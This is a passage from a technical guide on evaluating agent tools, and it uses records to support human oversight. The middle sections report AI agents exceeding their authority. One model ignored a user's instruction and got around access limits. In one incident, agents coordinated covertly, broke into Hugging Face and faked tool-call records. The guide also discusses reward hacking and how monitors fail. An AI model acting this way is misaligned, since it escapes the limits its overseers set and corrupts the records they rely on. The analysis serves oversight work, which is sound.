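Meta Harness could also have avoided its decline and preserved its 30 successes by keeping the version it had at the start of the second phase. Every new version it produced in that phase did worse.

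### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of tasks that agents already do reliably. The team reruns it after every change to check that agents can still do them. Anthropic suggests that agents should pass nearly all the tasks in the suite, and that tasks first used to measure progress can move into it once agents do them reliably. The team can also add a task for each fault it repairs. The patient record with missing pages would make a good one, because a later edit to shorten the tool's results might remove the line with the total number of readings.

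A rule that no task may fail is too strict. If a suite has 50 tasks and each passes 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of full runs, even when nothing has changed. Rerunning a failed task several times with both the old and new versions separates most chance failures from real regressions. For a few tasks, such as those that check for payments to the wrong person, one failure may be reason enough to stop.

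A suite in which everything passes can reveal damage but not progress, so the team also needs harder tasks to measure improvement.

### When the model changes

A tool that suits one model may hinder a newer one. Copilot code review's old search tools returned extra lines of code around each match. GitHub says that earlier models made fewer calls and were worse at gathering context, so returning more code at once helped. A newer model can fetch the lines it needs, so the extra text mostly adds cost.

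The team should therefore run the regression suite with each new model before switching to it. The comparison between old and new tools is also worth repeating. Suppose a longer description raised success from 60% to 70% with last year's model, while this year's model scores 85% with the short description and 84% with the long one. The longer text no longer helps, but it still adds tokens to every call. Without testing the short version again, the team would see only that success had risen to 84%, and might credit the longer description.

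A tool provider may not learn when its customers change models, but it can track the figures for each calling application separately. If errors from one application jump while errors from other applications don't, and the tool hasn't changed, a likely cause is a new model or prompt on the customer's side. The provider can then ask the customer about it and rerun its tests with any new model.

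## What the records contribute to human oversight

The people responsible for an agent can use the same traces that maintainers read to find out why a tool fails to check what the agent did with tools that worked. Chan and colleagues made an early policy case for this in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assesses three ways to make agents more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

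People who oversee AI agents use records in at least four ways, and a record good enough for one may be useless for another. The requirements in this table are inferences from the cases below, not a published standard.

| Use | Records needed | How quickly | Who must read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what agents do in general | Tool calls from many runs, with enough context to classify them | Within weeks or months | Researchers, who can work from grouped results |
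| Noticing a run that exceeds its authority | The whole run so far, and the limits that apply to it | Within minutes | A monitoring program, then a person who knows the task |
| Stopping the run in time | An alert that identifies the run and the limit it broke | Before the harm occurs | Somebody on duty with the power to stop it |
| Reconstructing the run afterwards | Full traces with times, and copies that the agent can't alter | Within days or months, if the records still exist | Investigators, including some from outside the company |

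### What agents do in general

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which customers' own agents use to access Claude, and on sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude classified the records, and analysts saw grouped results instead of individual conversations.

| Measure | Result |
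|---|---|
| API tool calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| API tool calls with a person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| API tool calls that appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Human involvement in API calls for the simplest tasks | 87% |
| Human involvement in API calls for highly complex tasks | 67% |
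| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| The same, for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Claude Code turns that users interrupted, for users with about 10 sessions | 5% |
| The same, for more experienced users | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. The median turn was about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch. But the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

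Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that a rule requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene.

The data fit that interpretation but don't establish that users' monitoring is effective. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those are mostly signs of an unhelpful agent, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that interpretation, because it sells the agent and fewer approval prompts make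 it more convenient to use.

The API figures have other limits. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so it treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from tests. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

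Most importantly for oversight, Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It can see that an agent sent an email, but not the whole series of actions that led to it. The analysis also drops groups with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but would hide a rare and dangerous use. Records like these can inform a policy on agents in general, but can't show whether a particular agent stayed within its limits.

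### Noticing a run that exceeds its authority

A single action can look harmless even when the run as a whole is not. Suppose a refund agent may pay up to $50 without approval, and it pays a $200 claim in four payments of $50. Each payment passes the limit check, so a reviewer needs to see all four, and to know that the limit applies to the whole claim, to spot the breach.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases from the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. A reader who didn't have the user's instruction could mistake the public submission for ordinary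 compliance with the benchmark's rules.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it took further steps to get past the check. It described its purpose openly in comments to the user and in its reasoning, so the text of the run contained evidence of its intent. A system that judged actions one at a time would not have put that evidence together.

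OpenAI paused access to the model, then introduced a monitor that reads each run as it happens. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user, who knows what the task was supposed to involve, then decides whether the alarm was false and the work can continue.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no rates. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine, but it timed out and did nothing. The low severity rating seems to give weight to that lucky outcome, and a user with important work running there might have rated it differently.

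OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor or a person would have detected it.

The monitor also has to cover the right agents. OpenAI had a system that reviewed its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes of completion. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, it covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and no real conversation triggered its highest severity level. But the Hugging Face incident happened in a research workload, and OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that such monitoring had concentrated on coding work rather than research.

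### Stopping a run in time

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their cybersecurity skills. Readers can use the technical report to compare the agents' actions with the times when people looked at them.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a shared software service as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed instances of both |
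| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | An alert reached responders, who traced the activity to the test. On-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared service unavailable | Another alert led responders to find that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
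| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert led responders to stop the tests and then to connect their own agents with the intrusion |

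The first alert came two weeks before the break-in. The people who received it correctly identified its source, including the message board, but then made the wrong decision. A plausible explanation is that they treated the activity as part of a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, and didn't ask whether these agents had permission to attack that target. More telemetry would have answered that question only if it had included the limits of the test.

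According to OpenAI, information also did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. In early July, they did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although a team had seen agents using the board in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

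In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's new rules make pausing the default when responders are unsure. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

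OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible but hard to assess, because the company expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it doesn't report how often the monitoring raises false alarms. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

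Even a fast alert may be too slow for ordinary tools. The refund call in the earlier example took 0.6 seconds, so an alert half an hour later could prevent further wrongful refunds but not the first one. In the GitHub case, OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method. For an irreversible action, the check has to come before the call, and the record is mainly evidence that the check took place.

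### Reconstructing a run afterwards

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The first visit began more than two weeks after the break-in ended.

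The investigators read about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

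The full traces mattered because they included the agents' reasoning. A list of network connections could have shown that agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but little about why. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report, which drew partly on METR's investigation, describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both organizations had access to detailed records, so even rich evidence leaves room for interpretation.

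The investigators faced four problems with the records:

- **Selection.** They first received about 285 traces, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only on the third visit did they get a broader set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. They revised their report substantially as they received more.
- **Missing times.** The traces had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. Ordinary spans would have included these times.
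- **Gaps.** Most traces lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of what agents did on the message board in the main week.
- **False entries.** In over 7% of the traces, agents had faked some of the recorded tool calls. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The false entries are a reason for investigators to have a second source. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the provider's log of calls is a separate record that the agent may be unable to change. An investigator could compare that log with the trace if both contain the same trace identifier. This is an inference, and METR did not test it.

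Many traces were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Reading 1,300 traces of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR expects that other errors remain.

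Outside investigators also depend on the company for access. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions together, but OpenAI set the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. A full investigation would also cover how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR estimates this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so records have to be kept for at least that long.

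### Records for developers and records for auditors

A developer and an auditor can look at the same refund and need to know different things.

| A developer asks | An auditor asks |
|---|---|
| Which version of the agent ran? | Who allowed this agent to issue refunds? |
| Which order number did it supply? | Did its permission cover this customer and this amount? |
| Did the call return an error? | Did the refund need approval, and who gave it? |
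| How much did the run cost? | Was there a spending limit, and did anything enforce it? |

TinyFish, a software company, argues in a commentary that OpenTelemetry's conventions answer the first set of questions but not the second. The specification supports this. The version published in spring 2026 has fields for an agent's identifier, name, description and version, but none for who authorised the run, the limits on it, or an approval. The fields for tool calls cover the tool, its arguments, its result and any error, but not whether the agent had permission to make the call.

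An auditor might still find some of this in the opt-in text, which the telemetry omits by default. The system instructions could include "refund no more than $50", and a user's message could include "yes, go ahead". But the instruction shows only what the agent was told, not whether any program enforced the limit, and the "yes" may refer to something other than the refund that followed.

The missing information may exist elsewhere, for example in a company's access-control system or in an approval form. The difficulty is then to connect it with the run. A team could add its own fields to the span for the refund call:

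```
authorised_by:    refunds-team-lead
permission:       refunds up to 50 USD per claim
permission_check: over limit, approval required
approval_id:      apr-291
approved_by:      j.ortiz
approved_action:  refund order 1042, 64 USD
approved_at:      14:01:52
```

These names and values are invented. The field `approved_action` matters most, because it lets an auditor compare what the person approved with what the agent did. If the agent refunded order 1047 instead, the record would contain the mismatch. The harness or the access-control system should write these fields, since an agent that records its own permissions could get them wrong or make them up.

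Missing identity is also a problem for tool providers, because a server that doesn't check who is calling can't keep a reliable record of its callers. TinyFish mentions a security scan of roughly 2,000 MCP servers in which none had authentication, although it doesn't explain how the servers were chosen.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for telemetry in this area, proposing that automatically collected evidence replace the forms and screenshots companies now use to show auditors that they control their AI systems. The proposed system scans monitoring data for unregistered AI systems and checks how systems are configured without reading prompts or customers' data.

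Monitoring records can reveal systems that teams have not declared, although a system that emits no telemetry would presumably stay hidden. Configuration checks provide more limited evidence. They can confirm that a refund agent has an approval step switched on, but not that the person who clicked "approve" looked at the order. An auditor would still have to question people and read a sample of runs.

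### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's main record-keeping and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Bandara and colleagues list systems for hiring, credit assessment, biometric identification and critical infrastructure as examples. In the Act, a "provider" (as distinct from a tool provider) is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

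| Duty | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Providers | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers, for the logs each controls | Keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
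| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers, who design for it, and deployers, who staff it | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployers | Watch the system's operation. If it may present a serious risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities |
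| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Providers | Report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them |

None of these duties applied yet in October 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

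Many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that handles refunds for lamps is probably not high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so the high-risk duties would probably not have covered OpenAI's July tests. However, separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

Tool providers have no logging duty under these articles. But if a company supplies a tool for use in a high-risk system, Article 25 requires a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. An MCP provider with customers in hiring or lending should therefore expect requests for logs, version histories and notice of changes.

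The Act requires logs that help people identify risks, but it doesn't generally require them to record who authorised an action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, a company could record every tool call with OpenTelemetry's fields and still have trouble showing that a competent person had supervised the agent.

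The Act requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene, which is close to the standard Anthropic recommends. It does not generally require a person to approve every action.

### Whether more data means more oversight

The case for recording more data is strongest for reconstructing what happened, since METR's findings improved as it received more traces. But extra data can use up the attention people need to notice a problem and stop a run.

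Suppose a company monitors a million runs a month, and the agent exceeds its authority in one of every 10,000. A monitor catches 90% of those 100 runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 840 hours a month, the full-time work of five people. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

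If the company monitors twice as many runs, the reviewing work doubles and the proportion of real alerts stays the same. If it instead adds a field that helps the monitor recognise permitted actions, and false alarms fall to 0.1% of harmless runs, there are about 1,090 alerts, which take 91 hours to review, and 8% are real. The numbers are invented, but they show why one field on an agent's permissions could improve oversight more than many extra fields on its performance.

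Approval requests also use up attention. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and many experienced users switch this off. Anthropic has since introduced an "auto mode", a middle course between manual review and no safeguards, in which model-based classifiers decide most approvals. This can save a person's attention for the actions that matter, but it also means that an action marked "approved" in the records may never have been seen by a person. An auditor needs to know whether a person or a classifier approved it.

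OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with its monitor for long runs. It made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often, and says this did not weaken the protection. A company can check a claim like that by recording both false alarms and harmful runs that people discovered in other ways. If the company counts only alerts, a monitor that misses more problems will look like an improvement.

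Even a good record can fail to prevent harm if people act on it too late. In the Hugging Face incident, the first alert and the evidence of administrator control both came before the break-in, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after it ended. A team could use the same data to measure how long it takes for the first harmful step to trigger an alert, for a person to read the alert, and for the run to be stopped after that. If most of the delay comes after someone reads the alert, the team should clarify who may decide to stop a run, because more instrumentation won't help.

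### How a redesigned tool changes supervision

Tool changes that help an agent finish its work also affect what its supervisors can see and control. The tool redesign experiments described earlier did not measure this effect, so most of what follows is inferred from how the tools work.

Merging tools gives a person fewer chances to step in. With three separate calls to list users, list events and create a meeting, a person could object after seeing the list of users. With a single `schedule_event` tool, they can object only to the call itself. This is worthwhile for reading and booking a room, since fewer prompts leave more attention for serious ones. But if one tool finds a customer, calculates a refund and pays it, the person would have to approve the payment before anyone knew the amount.

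A maintainer can keep most of the benefit by merging the steps that only read or calculate and leaving the irreversible step separate. A `prepare_refund` tool could return the order, the amount and the rule that applies, and `pay_refund` could then issue exactly that refund. The agent makes two calls instead of four or five, and the reviewer sees a complete proposal. The reviewer may be able to supervise better than with the original tools, because they don't have to piece the refund together from separate requests.

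If a maintainer merges the steps, the tool's code should still emit a span for each internal step. Otherwise the trace will show that a refund went wrong but not whether the lookup, the calculation or the payment caused the error.

Clear labels also help reviewers. A reviewer who sees the request "run `update_record` with mode 3" can't easily tell what it will do, but is unlikely to misread "permanently delete 214 customer records." MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or potentially destructive, and a harness can use the mark to decide when to ask for approval. Under the specification, applications should not trust these marks unless they trust the server, because a careless or malicious provider could mark a deletion tool as read-only.

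Shortening a tool's result can remove evidence that a reviewer needs. If a tool leaves out identifiers to save tokens, the trace may no longer show which of two customers called Jane Smith the agent looked up. The tool can return the short version to the agent and write the full identifier to the span, where the reviewer can see it.

Changes to tools can also break the checks that supervisors rely on. The earlier check for the refund agent searched for runs that called `refund_order` and required each of them to call `get_refund_policy`. If a maintainer renames the first tool, the check finds no refunds and reports that it skipped the test. If a maintainer moves the policy lookup inside the refund tool, every refund fails the check. Either change could still pass all its tests on held-out tasks. The maintainer should therefore tell whoever runs the monitoring before releasing a change, and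 rerun the checks on traces from the new version.

Better tools may also give agents less reason to exceed their authority. According to Axios, OpenAI's investigation found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. The first attempt to break into the shared service, in May, came from an agent whose task depended on files that it had no permitted way to reach. A plain error message would help an agent in that position: "These files are not available here. Report the task as blocked." The message can't replace a real barrier, because a persistent model might ignore it. But it would give the agent an acceptable way to stop, and a reviewer could much more easily recognise a later attempt to reach the files as a breach.

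## When the measured quantities become the goal

Maintainers can seldom measure directly how well a tool serves its users, so they rely on proxies such as error counts, costs and judges' scores. A proxy that is a good guide while people only watch it can become a bad one once they use it to choose tools. When Netflix tested AT-AT on its production servers, one server's reward score rose by more than half even though agents completed none of its test tasks before or after the redesign.

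### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

*Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If such errors are common enough, the highest-scoring candidates will tend to be the ones that the measure badly overrates.

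Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identified four mechanisms behind the law, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Suppose a maintainer tests many versions of a refund tool and picks the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck. If the versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the noise in the test, a version that scores 6 points above average is probably only about 3 points better:

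expected true advantage = measured advantage × 2² / (2² + 2²) = 6 × 0.5 = 3

(The formula assumes that both quantities are normally distributed.) *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest mechanism to deal with, because Bayes' rule provides this kind of correction.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the usual range stops holding outside it. Cutting a search tool's results from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 might help agents by removing fields they never use, but cutting them to 50 might also remove the order numbers they need. This mechanism is harder to anticipate because a chart of the first few cuts would show steady improvement, with no sign of the sudden loss to come.

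*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in causal Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers that are better only because they tend to contain more information. Making answers longer won't make them more informative. Similarly, agent runs with few tool calls may succeed more often because their tasks are easy. Limiting each run to five calls would then interrupt the hard tasks without making them easier.

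Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a person or system games the proxy. If a company ranks tools by how often agents choose them, a tool provider could add "always try this tool first" to the tool's description. Agents can also game their own scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but that later ones might be able to. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems. METR believes they did this mainly to find out how their test was scored.

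### Errors that disappear from the count

Suppose agents make 1,000 calls to an order lookup tool, not counting retries. The tool returns an error in 200 cases, for instance because the agent included a prefix that the tool doesn't accept. The error message explains the correct format, which helps agents recover in 150 of these cases. The other 50 end in failure.

A maintainer who wants fewer errors might change an order-lookup tool to return an empty result instead of an error. Agents would then conclude that the order doesn't exist and tell the customer so.

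| | Error message | Empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured errors | 200 | 0 |
| Cases in which the agent recovers | 150 | 0 |
| Real failures | 50 | 200 |

The measured error rate falls from 20% to zero, while the real failure rate rises from 5% to 20%. Each recovery took at least one extra call, so the total number of calls also falls, from at least 1,150 to 1,000, a drop of at least 13%. Anyone who looked only at the measured error rate and the number of calls would approve the change.

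This is causal Goodhart in its strong form. Errors accompany failures, but the error message was helping agents avoid failures. Removing it left the wrong format in place. A maintainer could instead make the tool accept the prefix, which would prevent all 200 problems. Measured errors would fall to zero after either change, so the error count can't be used to tell them apart.

The example assumes that no agent questions the empty result. If agents recovered in a share *s* of the 200 cases, there would be 200 × (1 − *s*) failures, so the change does harm whenever *s* is below 75%. Some agents would probably recover. In the *Taxi* case, a search tool wrongly reported no matches, and agents often tried something else and finished the task. But an agent that reads "no such order" has little reason to suspect the format.

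### Effort follows the measure

Economists have studied a related problem in wage design. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure well. A bonus for the measured duties draws effort away from the others, so their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist.

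Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this argument to AI agents. They assume that the quality of an agent's work has several aspects, that an evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent has limited effort to divide among them. Let *w* be the true importance of an aspect and *r* its weight in the evaluation. Let *λ*, between 0 and 1, be the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if each aspect had this weight:

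measured aspect: *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

unmeasured aspect: (1 − *λ*)*w*

The same model can describe an optimiser with limited time to spend on a tool. Suppose that low error rates and complete results matter equally (*w* = 1 for both), but the evaluation covers only errors (*r* = 1), and *λ* is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 for errors and 0.5 for completeness. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the optimiser scores highest by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights. Out of 100 units of effort, 80 go to errors and 20 to completeness.

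| | Effort on errors | Effort on completeness | Quality on errors | Quality on completeness | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split for users | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Split under this evaluation | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |

The measured aspect improves by 26%, while total quality falls by 5%. Nothing in this requires deception or a defect in the optimiser.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, namely whether the agent used it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passed the right output from one to the other. With *T* tools, if a fixed share *α* of the pairs interact, the number of things to check is at least

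*T* + *αT*(*T* − 1)/2

With *α* = 0.1, the total is 14.5 for 10 tools and 118 for 40. One check per tool would cover at most 69% of the total in the first case and 34% in the second. This share approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless the team's spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs of tools.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that a fixed share of tool pairs interact. Adding a weather tool to a set of refund tools creates many new pairs, but hardly any of them interact. If each tool interacts with only a few others, no matter how many tools there are, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage need not shrink. The formula also treats all checks as equally important, although a team would normally start with the ones that can cost somebody money.

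Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score for a run could cover everything. They reply that an agent can learn very little about the separate aspects of the run from a single number. This seems too strong, because the agent in their own model maximises a single weighted sum. If that sum included every aspect at its true importance, the agent would put its effort where users wanted it. A score's usefulness therefore depends on which aspects affect it, and many of them affect a check that the right customer received the right refund.

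The paper acknowledges that the distortion is smaller when aspects improve together, as when a clearer description both prevents errors and leads agents to request complete results. It also suggests testing for the problem by giving the same model larger and larger toolsets and measuring the aspects that the evaluation leaves out. The paper does not carry out this test, so it gives a reason to expect the problem but no evidence of its size.

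Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, cites their result and adds that the problem gets worse as a system ranks more candidates, because the winner is more likely to be one that the evaluation overrates. Akhbari calls this the "overfitting tax". It applies to any optimiser that tries many versions of a tool and keeps the one with the best score, however well it generates those versions.

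### Three production servers at Netflix

AT-AT's trial at Netflix shows how several measures can give conflicting results for the same redesign. Ravichandran and colleagues chose three heavily used MCP servers that had enough distinct requests with actionable failures, and whose descriptions they could change in a test environment. These servers are not typical, because the researchers picked ones with something to fix.

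They sampled real requests and ran each held-out request twice, once with the old descriptions and once with the new. The redesign used the same number of other requests: 10 for developer tools, 5 for workplace messages and 11 for engineering guidance. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the user for at most four turns.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each run met its success criteria. The reward for a run was then

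*r* = 1 if the run met the criteria

*r* = ½ × (accepted calls / eligible calls) if it did not

Eligible calls exclude those that the harness blocked and those that the researchers classed as environmental. Accepted calls are the eligible ones that didn't return an error. If an agent failed a task after ten eligible calls, four of which returned errors, its reward was ½ × 6/10 = 0.3. (A failed run with no eligible calls earned nothing.)

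The same model also gave each answer a content score. It turned the success criteria into a checklist of three to seven points and marked each as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). The content score is the average. These are the results on the test tasks:

| Server and descriptions | Passed | Reward | Content | Calls | Errors | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools, old | 8 of 10 | 90.0% | 88.3% | 176 | 15 | $0.956 |
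| Developer tools, new | 8 of 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 133 | 10 | $0.737 |
| Workplace messages, old | 0 of 5 | 22.3% | 37.7% | 121 | 73 | $0.442 |
| Workplace messages, new | 0 of 5 | 35.1% | 36.7% | 86 | 37 | $0.276 |
| Engineering guidance, old | 6 of 11 | 77.3% | 64.7% | 114 | 0 | $0.288 |
| Engineering guidance, new | 8 of 11 | 86.4% | 69.0% | 76 | 0 | $0.235 |

On the messaging server, no run passed, so the whole reward was partial credit for accepted calls. The average share of accepted calls, which is twice the mean reward here, rose from 44.6% to 70.2%. Agents got better at calling the tools, which may be a step toward completing such tasks, but no simulated user got a satisfactory answer, and the content score fell by a point.

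The formula would also reward a much worse change. If the server had returned empty results instead of all its errors, every failed run with at least one eligible call would have earned half a point. Mean reward would have reached 50% without any run passing. AT-AT couldn't make that change because it edited only descriptions. One of its edits told agents not to mistake a lack of access for an empty result.

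The half-point also makes the damage in the order-lookup example look smaller. Suppose each of the 1,000 lookups is a separate task, and a failed run makes only that one call. With error messages, 950 tasks succeed and 50 get no reward, so the mean reward is 95%. With empty results, 800 succeed and 200 get half a point each, so the mean reward is 90%. The success rate falls by 15 percentage points, but the mean reward falls by only 5.

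On the developer tools server, eight of the ten tasks passed with each version, and the two failures each earned the full half-point both times. The reward therefore stayed at 90%, while the content score fell by 8.3 points. Over ten tasks, that drop equals one answer losing about five sixths of its marks, so a single bad run could explain it. The drop could also mean that agents searched less and gave less detailed answers. They made 24% fewer calls, and this explains most of the fall in errors, because the error rate per call only went from 8.5% to 7.5%. Reading the ten pairs of answers might show why the content score fell.

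The engineering guidance server has the best results. Two more tasks passed, the content score rose, and agents made a third fewer calls. The agreement between these measures is encouraging, but the passes and content score aren't independent, because the same model judged both using the same criteria.

All three samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Across the servers, agents passed 14 of 26 tasks with the old descriptions and 16 with the new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The redesign cost $1.34 for developer tools, $6.94 for workplace messages and $7.68 for engineering guidance. If the savings held up, AT-AT would pay for itself after about 7, 42 and 145 sessions respectively. Those figures exclude the cost of testing and any loss in answer quality.

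### Judges that pass failed runs

The Netflix judge had several safeguards. It wrote the success criteria before either run, read one trace at a time, and wasn't told which version of the tools had produced it. For the content score, it had to support any credit with an exact quotation from the trace, and a program lowered the score if the quotation wasn't there.

However, it wrote the criteria from the user's request alone, without the correct answer. In one case, the user asked what a certain performance metric measures and how its labels are assigned. The criteria required a clear definition and an explanation of the labelling rule, so a confident but wrong definition could meet them unless something in the trace contradicted it.

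Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied judges that pass failed runs. An agent may politely confirm a booking even though the booking call failed, and a judge swayed by the confident wording will pass the run. They argue that wrong passes matter more than wrong failures, because a wrong pass can put a broken agent into use, while a wrong failure usually leads only to a retry.

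A program wrote the judge's instructions. It tried different instructions on runs with known outcomes and kept those that led the judge to agree with the outcomes most often. On customer service runs new to both judges, the false-pass rate was 17.3% for a judge with general instructions and 11.5% for the judge with the program's instructions.

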